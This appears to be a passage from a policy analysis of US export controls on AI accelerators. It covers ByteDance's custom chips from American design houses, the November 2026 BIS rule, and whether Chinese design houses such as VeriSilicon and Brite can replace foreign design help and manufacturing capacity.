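The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for rented computing power from chips in 3A090, including those in the lower category. About 5,200 of the large unlicensed chips together have 12 million TPP, and a million of them have 193 times as much. The threshold doesn't apply to these chips because they are outside 3A090, and no similar ceiling limits how many ByteDance can buy.

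TPP is a poor guide to how useful the chips would be, however, and the errors don't all point the same way.

Permitted chips are probably more useful than their combined TPP suggests, because of their memory. When a language model writes an answer, the processor has to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Nvidia's H20 had about a seventh of the H100's TPP but slightly faster memory, which is why Chinese companies wanted it for running models. Seven permitted chips, each with memory as fast as an H100's, would together have seven times the H100's memory speed. According to Counterpoint Research, Qualcomm's range for China includes a memory technology called High Bandwidth Compute.

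Seven chips sharing one job have to exchange intermediate results, which takes time that a single chip would have spent calculating. Training usually loses more time this way than answering users' questions does, because it connects far more chips. ByteDance has some good networking equipment. It had already bought Broadcom's Tomahawk switch chips and its Bailly switch for AI clusters, according to The Edge Malaysia, and Alphawave's links would also help.

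Splitting the same work across more chips also uses more power, since each chip has its own memory and links to run. The companies haven't published power figures, so outsiders can't estimate the electricity bill. That bill may matter less to Beijing than to an American cloud company, because power is less scarce in China.

About 65 dies of 800 square millimetres fit on a standard wafer, so a million chips would need more than 15,000 wafers, even if every die worked. ByteDance would have to get that capacity from a foundry whose American clients are already competing for it. The engineering fee matters less at this scale, since a design that cost $300 million would add $300 to each chip.

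ByteDance can probably afford this strategy. It was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, more than twice the previous year's, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027, according to DoNews. It also took out a $30 billion loan in September. The strategy would be much less attractive to a start-up with 0.1% of ByteDance's budget.

### Compliance or evasion

The export regulations forbid transactions intended to evade them, but a chip that is actually below the limits generally doesn't need a licence if the client isn't on the Entity List. If Qualcomm states the chip's performance correctly and sells to ByteDance under its own name, it has complied with the rules.

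It is harder to judge whether such chips defeat the purpose of the limits. Officials knew when they wrote the limits that companies would design products to fit beneath them. Nvidia had done so with the A800 and H800 by slowing the links between chips while keeping most of their computing performance. BIS responded in October 2023 by replacing the link speed test with one for performance density, partly to keep buyers from combining many smaller chips. It also created a lower category for chips whose export it wanted to be notified of but not necessarily block. A company that designs a chip to fit under the limits can reasonably argue that BIS meant to allow it.

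Staying under the limits puts ByteDance at a real disadvantage to American companies that can buy the best accelerators, which is what the controls are meant to do. ByteDance gets less computing power from each wafer and needs more chips, memory and wiring to do the same work. The disadvantage grows as the best accelerators improve and the limits stay fixed. It takes seven of the large unlicensed chips to match an H100 and sixteen to match an Ironwood.

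The opposing case rests on total computing power. The density limit makes combining chips expensive, but a company with $70 billion to spend can afford it. BIS already restricts quantity for better chips. Its January 2026 licensing policy caps Chinese purchases of chips in the H200's class at half of American shipments, and BIS also limits rented computing power by total TPP. It would be odd if the only chips a Chinese company could buy in unlimited quantities were ones an American design house had designed to fit the rules.

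A custom chip can also be more useful to ByteDance within the limits than a standard chip. Nvidia reduced the performance of a general-purpose GPU until it could be sold in China, whereas a design house can design for the limits from the start. It can give ByteDance as much computing performance as the rules allow and devote the rest of the design to memory and links, which BIS doesn't count toward the limits. It can also drop number formats that ByteDance's models don't use. Since TPP is based on the format with the highest result, removing one fast format might bring a chip under the limit without slowing ByteDance's work.

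The advantage is greatest for a client that knows its workload well, as ByteDance does. It runs TikTok's recommendations and the chatbot Doubao at very large scale, and can measure which parts of a chip limit the performance of each.

The third worry is that ByteDance will learn chip design from Broadcom. In June 2024 ByteDance was advertising hundreds of semiconductor jobs, including 15 for designers of custom chips, and was poaching staff from Chinese AI chip firms, according to The Edge Malaysia. Less than two years later, Bloomberg's sources said that it had a finished design of its own. Engineers who have worked on one chip with Broadcom would be better at the next, and could use the same skills on chips with a TPP above 2,400. But the timing doesn't prove that Broadcom taught them much. ByteDance could have learned as much from the people it hired, and a client with a turnkey contract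 may see little of the design house's methods.

The chips are easier to defend as compliance than the engineering help. BIS set the limit on chips and can lower it, as it has before. It has no similar limit on what a client may learn from a legal project. If ByteDance learns enough to need less help with its next design, lowering the chip limit won't reverse that.

Neither side can say how many chips ByteDance is getting. Qualcomm, MediaTek and Broadcom are approved designers, so foundries don't have to include their chips in the quarterly reports to BIS. Officials would have to ask the companies for the number, whether they think a million such chips would be harmless or would defeat the controls.

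### Responses in Washington and Beijing

Washington has not publicly singled out ByteDance's custom chips as it has Nvidia's. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that support for tighter controls has grown in both parties, with many Republicans signalling that they would back a bill. The anger it describes is directed at Nvidia. Elizabeth Warren's July demand for records, published by the Senate Banking Committee, concerned enforcement of the AI chip controls in general.

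That could change quickly. Morrison Foerster notes that even before the November rule, people expected Congress to scrutinize chip diversion intensely. An American company selling millions of accelerators to TikTok's owner is an obvious subject for a hearing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publicly explains that rule in terms of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. So a design house may need to look beyond BIS to learn whether its chip for ByteDance is politically safe.

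Nvidia's H20 is the most relevant precedent, because the US government required licences for it by letter even though it was under the limits. Tom's Hardware points out that Qualcomm is reviving the strategy that ended with Nvidia's accelerator sales in China close to zero. The risk is greater for a design house than it was for Nvidia, because a chip designed around ByteDance's workload has no other buyer. A letter sent after tape-out could leave Qualcomm or MediaTek with a large stock of chips it can't sell.

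China's foreign ministry condemned the November rule the day after its release. Asked about the rule as a whole, spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", said it broke understandings between the Chinese and U.S. governments, and promised necessary measures in response, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026).

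Beijing may not want ByteDance to rely on Qualcomm either. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese buyers are being "nudged" towards Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese accelerator company. The Next Web reports that the authorities had told ByteDance and other large firms to refuse American investment unless they had clearance. Beijing could easily put pressure on Qualcomm, which depends on Chinese phone makers. Beijing could also let the purchases continue while domestic chips are in short supply, which seems to have been its approach so far.

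### The November 2026 rule and ByteDance's projects

The new rule doesn't change the performance limits, so it doesn't make any of the reported chips illegal to sell. It could still stop a foundry from making some of them, because foundries now need a licence for any advanced logic chip from a Chinese designer. The rule's effect on each project therefore depends on whether ByteDance or its supplier counts as the designer, a term BIS hasn't defined.

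Qualcomm's catalogue chips should be safe. Qualcomm designed them, and a foundry can rely on its datasheet.

ByteDance's own chip faces the most difficulty. If The Next Web is right that ByteDance had completed the design before Qualcomm became involved, ByteDance would most likely count as the designer, and Qualcomm's help with production may not change that. Qualcomm could argue that it drew the layout and can vouch for the chip's speed. TSMC would have to decide whether to accept that argument, and in November it was holding back orders while it checked them.

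The same problem affects ByteDance's CPU. It is probably well below the limits, but a foundry needs the licence however slow the chip is. BIS tightened this rule to keep AI chips from Chinese companies, but it could delay ByteDance's CPU and let Qualcomm's accelerators through.

MediaTek's chip lies somewhere in between. MediaTek designs only part of Google's TPU, and Google designs the rest. If MediaTek offered ByteDance the same arrangement, ByteDance would have designed the die that does the arithmetic. MediaTek has a much stronger claim to be the designer if it designs the whole chip from ByteDance's requirements. The rule therefore gives Chinese clients a reason to hand more of the work to the design house. The design house would then know more about the chip, which would help officials who ask it for information, and ByteDance would probably learn less.

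Going to Samsung wouldn't avoid the problem, since the rule affects its foundry too, as 이 reported. Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day exemption for certain shipments already on their way, but this wouldn't ordinarily help with wafers still in the factory.

The rental restrictions may increase ByteDance's demand for chips outside 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts commercial recommender systems, so foreign data centres can keep using advanced accelerators to choose TikTok videos. The exemption doesn't cover training a large model for Doubao on the same machines. A data centre that was already providing ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP for such work has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS will consider applications case by case. A data centre that serves ByteDance only with chips outside 3A090 won't have to apply, but one that uses 3A090.b chips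 will if it passes the threshold.

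## Whether Chinese clients can turn to design houses at home

A Chinese company that can't hire Broadcom or Alchip can buy most of the same engineering from VeriSilicon, a design house in Shanghai. VeriSilicon had RMB 18.57 billion (about $2.6 billion) of unfilled orders at the end of September 2026, according to its third-quarter report (芯原股份, *2026年第三季度报告*, 2026). That was 3.7 times the total nine months earlier. Chinese clients have a domestic option for design work, as the CSIS argument about substitution assumes. Getting the chips made is harder, because VeriSilicon has no factory and buys most of its wafers abroad.

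### VeriSilicon

VeriSilicon has been in business since 2001 and had more than 1,800 research and development staff at the end of 2025. Its services range from writing a specification to delivering tested chips, and it licenses its own circuit blocks for graphics, video and AI arithmetic. Its 2025 revenue was RMB 3.15 billion (about $440 million), less than half of Alchip's. Production brought in RMB 1.49 billion of that and design work RMB 877 million, according to 德勤华永's *关于芯原微电子(上海)股份有限公司2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复* (2026), a letter to the Shanghai stock exchange from Deloitte's Chinese affiliate.

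The exchange asked whether VeriSilicon was merely reselling other companies' chips. The auditor replied that VeriSilicon had designed every chip it produced for clients in 2025, chosen the foundries, and taken responsibility for quality and delivery. VeriSilicon therefore knows as much about a client's chip as a turnkey house in Taiwan does, but BIS can't easily inspect the company's files in Shanghai.

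VeriSilicon's growth in 2026 came mostly from AI chips for Chinese clients. Sales in China rose 126 percent in the first half of the year and made up 70 percent of revenue (张, 2026, *AI订单爆发营收大增91%，芯原股份上半年仍亏6亿元！定下2027年净利润转正目标*). Unfilled orders rose from RMB 5.1 billion at the end of March to RMB 12.4 billion at the end of June. More than 81 percent of the September total was for data processing, mainly custom AI chips.

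A few very large contracts may explain the jump. VeriSilicon signed RMB 15.1 billion of new orders between 1 January and 17 August, 90 percent of them related to AI computing, but only about RMB 2 billion more by 30 October. The company's percentages imply that roughly a third of that later amount was for AI. VeriSilicon lost RMB 869 million in the first nine months of the year, and its order book is worth about a fifth of what Broadcom earned from custom accelerators in a single quarter.

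VeriSilicon still depends on other countries for much of what goes into a chip. It doesn't name its suppliers, but its descriptions suggest who some of them are. In 2025 the largest was a distributor for a South Korean company, almost certainly Samsung, which accounted for 28.5 percent of VeriSilicon's purchases. An American foundry accounted for 16.8 percent and a Taiwanese one, evidently TSMC, for 9.2 percent. A foundry listed in mainland China, probably SMIC, accounted for only 6.9 percent.

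It also relies on outside companies for design software and some circuit blocks. The SerDes circuit in its own catalogue runs at up to 16 gigabits per second, while its platform for large AI chips uses 56- and 112-gigabit links, so the faster circuits may well come from other suppliers. MediaTek is working on 400-gigabit links. Fast links are one of the main reasons clients hire Broadcom and Marvell, and a Chinese client would probably notice the difference in speed when connecting thousands of chips.

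These foreign ties give Washington some influence over VeriSilicon. Its largest client in 2025, with 16 percent of revenue, was an American e-commerce and cloud company whose description fits Amazon. VeriSilicon screens its customers against US lists and says that companies on the Entity List account for less than 0.5 percent of its annual revenue. VeriSilicon could lose its design software and its American clients if BIS added it to the Entity List. A project that moves from Alchip to VeriSilicon is harder for American officials to see, but they still have some influence over it.

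### Brite and the in-house chip units

Brite Semiconductor, also in Shanghai, has closer ties to China's own foundry, SMIC. SMIC founded Brite with the design firm Open-Silicon and venture capital investors, according to Design & Reuse's *Brite Semiconductor*. That undated profile describes turnkey services for 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips. Those processes are far too old for a leading accelerator but good enough for many military electronics.

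In December 2023 Reuters reported that Brite offered design services to at least six Chinese military suppliers. It had reviewed company statements, regulatory filings, tenders and articles by Chinese military researchers. SMIC, which was already on the Entity List, was Brite's second-largest shareholder and top supplier, according to the version of the report in the Taipei Times. Brite nevertheless had funding from an American venture capital firm and access to software from Synopsys and Cadence. Reuters found no evidence that these relationships broke any rules.

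Brite wasn't on the Entity List at the time. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, reviewed the findings in *China chip firm powered by US tech and money avoids Biden's crackdown* (Alper and Baptista, 2023) and said Brite looked like a candidate for the list. A week later, Senator Marco Rubio complained to the Commerce Department in *Letter to Commerce on Brite Semiconductor* (Rubio, 2023) that American companies were helping Brite design chips. The government restricted only the most advanced design software, under a rule he called narrow and favourable to industry.

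Alchip's work for Phytium had raised much the same worry about military clients. But Alchip dropped Phytium within days of Phytium being put on the list. Brite has less reason to drop such a client, since its main supplier is also on the list and Brite receives state help as a "little giant", a status the Chinese government gave it in 2021. If a foreign house refuses a client with military links, the client may find another with fewer reservations.

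Some Chinese companies don't need a contract design house. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, launched an accelerator called the Zhenwu M890 in May 2026 and said it was three times as fast as its predecessor. Baidu has its own accelerators too. Morgan Stanley expected Alibaba and Baidu to each have roughly 5 percent of China's AI accelerator market in 2026, behind Huawei with 62 percent and Cambricon with 14 percent, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*.

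Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026. If Morgan Stanley measured market shares by revenue, and nearly all of Huawei's sales are in China, the whole Chinese market is worth roughly $19 billion and the Alibaba and Baidu chips about $1 billion each. Each is a substantial business for an in-house team, though much smaller than Google's TPU programme.

### Why Chinese companies are moving to custom chips

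*China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* (Li, July 2026) reported that China's leading AI model developers were moving deeper into chip design. Li attributed this to growing demand for running models, tighter US controls on Nvidia's GPUs, and limits on Huawei's capacity and software.

Other reports make the shift sound larger than it is, because they use "ASIC" for any specialised AI chip that isn't a GPU. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) presents the choice between GPUs and ASICs as the central debate in the Chinese industry. The Next Web counts Huawei and Cambricon as ASIC makers, though each sells the same chips to many buyers, as Nvidia does. Of the four companies in Morgan Stanley's forecast, only Alibaba and Baidu are cloud companies designing chips largely for their own use, and together they have about a tenth of the market.

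American export limits affect which chips a Chinese cloud company has to consider when deciding whether to design its own accelerator. Amazon has to compare Trainium with Nvidia's best chips, while a Chinese company has to compare its design with chips like Nvidia's H20, Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690. The Huawei and Cambricon chips generate text 50 to 150 percent faster than the H20, according to Morgan Stanley. The H20 is easy to beat because Nvidia built it to comply with the export limits.

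Beijing's purchasing policy is another factor. By May 2026 Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was effectively zero, according to The Next Web. The article calls the H20 the most powerful chip Nvidia may sell there, but BIS had been willing to consider licences for the more powerful H200 since January. The strict conditions on those licences could account for some of the missing sales. But Chinese buyers were also under official pressure to choose Huawei and Cambricon, so American rules alone probably don't explain a share of zero. The Chinese government also has money in the design business through its national chip fund, which owns 5 percent of VeriSilicon.

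The third cause is economic and doesn't depend on either government's policy. Google, Amazon and Meta commission their own chips even though they can buy any GPU Nvidia makes. A Chinese company that answers questions from hundreds of millions of users with a few models would have the same reason to want a custom chip, even if the United States lifted every restriction.

VeriSilicon's sales give a rough idea of how much American and Chinese policy adds to demand for Chinese design houses. In the first half of 2026, its overseas sales rose 41 percent and its Chinese sales rose 126 percent. If ordinary demand would also have raised Chinese sales by 41 percent, about two thirds of the growth in China came from causes specific to the country. The true share could be quite different, because overseas clients buy a different mix of chips. The comparison also can't separate the effect of American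 export controls from that of Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers, since both push Chinese clients towards VeriSilicon. The journalist Xinmei Shen attributed the company's record third quarter of 2025 to AI demand and Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency.

China was trying to replace foreign suppliers before the first limits on AI chips in October 2022, although critics of the controls say they created the competition they were meant to prevent. The state invested in the equipment maker AMEC in 2015, and VeriSilicon and Brite were in business long before the limits. The American share of worldwide chip design revenue fell from more than 50 percent in 2015 to 46 percent in 2020, according to Reinsch and Junusova, partly because of growth in South Korea.

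Neither Chinese policy nor American export controls alone explains the timing of VeriSilicon's growth. Its revenue was flat at RMB 2.3 billion in 2023 and 2024, after two rounds of American limits. New orders then doubled in 2025 and nearly tripled in the first ten months of 2026. This growth came after TSMC halted production for Chinese AI customers in November 2024 and the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20 in April 2025, but it also coincided with a worldwide boom in AI spending. Most likely, Chinese policy helped keep capable suppliers in business, and tighter controls and the boom together brought them new orders.

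### The suspension of design-software sales in 2025

The American suspension of design-software sales in May 2025 looks like a natural experiment in whether Chinese customers can do without American tools. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA couldn't supply those customers for just over a month, so the customers' work should have suffered unless they could easily replace the American tools.

Chinese chip companies took the threat seriously. GigaDevice, which makes memory chips and microcontrollers, warned investors that the order could hurt its business. Bamboo Works' *GigaDevice eyes Hong Kong IPO as internal and external challenges bite* says GigaDevice relies heavily on imported tools because Chinese alternatives are still of relatively low quality.

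The suspension had no obvious effect on VeriSilicon, which signed RMB 1.2 billion of new orders in the second quarter of 2025, RMB 1.6 billion in the third and RMB 2.7 billion in the fourth, each a record for the company. But an interruption of a few weeks is weak evidence of what a lasting one would do, because engineers can often carry on for a while with software they have already installed. They would run into trouble later, when a foundry updated its process design kit and they couldn't get compatible tools.

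The restriction was also too short to show whether customers would switch to Chinese suppliers. Reinsch and Junusova cite a count in which 87 of the world's 140 design-software companies were Chinese. But designing a chip involves more than 40 steps, and only a few companies, including the three American suppliers, have software for all of them. A Chinese design house could use local tools for some steps and still need American ones to finish an advanced chip.

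If Washington stopped Broadcom and Alchip from helping Chinese clients but let Synopsys keep selling software to VeriSilicon, the clients could go to VeriSilicon and still get chips designed with American software. Restricting both design services and software would hurt the clients much more, at least until Chinese software improved, but it would also give Chinese engineers their strongest reason yet to improve it.

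### Design skill or production

China has engineers who can design chips for the processes its own foundries can run. VeriSilicon earned 55 percent of its design revenue from chips at 7 nanometres or below in the first nine months of 2026, and about 29 of its 110 current projects were in that range. It has completed designs at 5 and 4 nanometres. It has less experience with the very largest AI chips. By the first half of 2026, one chip based on its generative AI platform had reached tape-out, whereas Broadcom has worked on many generations of Google's TPU.

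Alchip and GUC are ahead of Chinese design houses at 3 and 2 nanometres, but a client can use that experience only with a foundry that makes such chips, and SMIC doesn't. A client that has to manufacture in China therefore loses little without Alchip's 2-nanometre team.

Production is much harder to replace. No reliable public figures exist for SMIC's output of advanced wafers or China's output of HBM, so most of the evidence comes from customers. Li mentions Huawei's limited capacity as a reason for AI companies to design their own chips, but designing more chips doesn't add manufacturing capacity. If a chip needs an advanced process and can't be made abroad, the company has to compete for SMIC's wafers with Huawei, which has most of the market and more political influence than any start-up.

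SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer. It has no EUV machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes, and each extra pass can add defects. If only one die in three worked, a million chips of 800 square millimetres would take about 46,000 wafers, compared with about 15,000 if every die worked.

VeriSilicon's results are consistent with a shortage of manufacturing capacity rather than of engineers. Its design revenue more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its production revenue rose only 6 percent, to RMB 736 million. At that rate it would need about five years to fill the more than RMB 15 billion of production orders it holds. The company expects such orders to take 6 to 18 months, depending partly on clients' plans and foundries' schedules. To deliver them all within 18 months, it would need enough output from its foundries to more than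 triple its quarterly production revenue. Most of the orders are only a few months old, so some delay is normal and the figures don't prove a shortage.

VeriSilicon published those figures on 30 October, 20 days before BIS began requiring foundries to get a licence for any advanced logic chip from a Chinese designer, which includes VeriSilicon. Its American clients might avoid the requirement if they count as the designers of their own chips, but its Chinese clients can't. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the order book this affects, but custom AI chips usually need an advanced process, and SMIC supplied only a small part of VeriSilicon's purchases in 2025.

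Memory is a further difficulty, because US rules control loose HBM stacks but not stacks inside a finished accelerator below the limits. A client that moves its whole project to China, including packaging, therefore gives up a legal source of foreign HBM. It must then rely on stockpiles, smuggling or Chinese memory makers such as CXMT, which the House Select Committee on China considers well behind. VeriSilicon's AI platform can also use LPDDR, which was developed for phones and is cheaper and easier to get than HBM, but much slower.

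Good engineering can partly offset the shortages of wafers and HBM. A layout that gets 20 percent more performance from the same area adds as much computing capacity as 20 percent more wafers would, and a design that uses memory efficiently needs fewer HBM stacks. Foreign design help would therefore still be useful to a client that manufactures at SMIC, perhaps more so because wafers are scarce. American design houses can't legally give that help for SMIC's advanced lines, but Taiwanese ones sometimes can.

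For most Chinese clients, a foreign design house's standing with a foundry now matters more than its engineering. TSMC can rely on a datasheet from MediaTek or Qualcomm if it accepts that they designed the chip, but it can't rely on one from VeriSilicon, however good VeriSilicon's engineers are.
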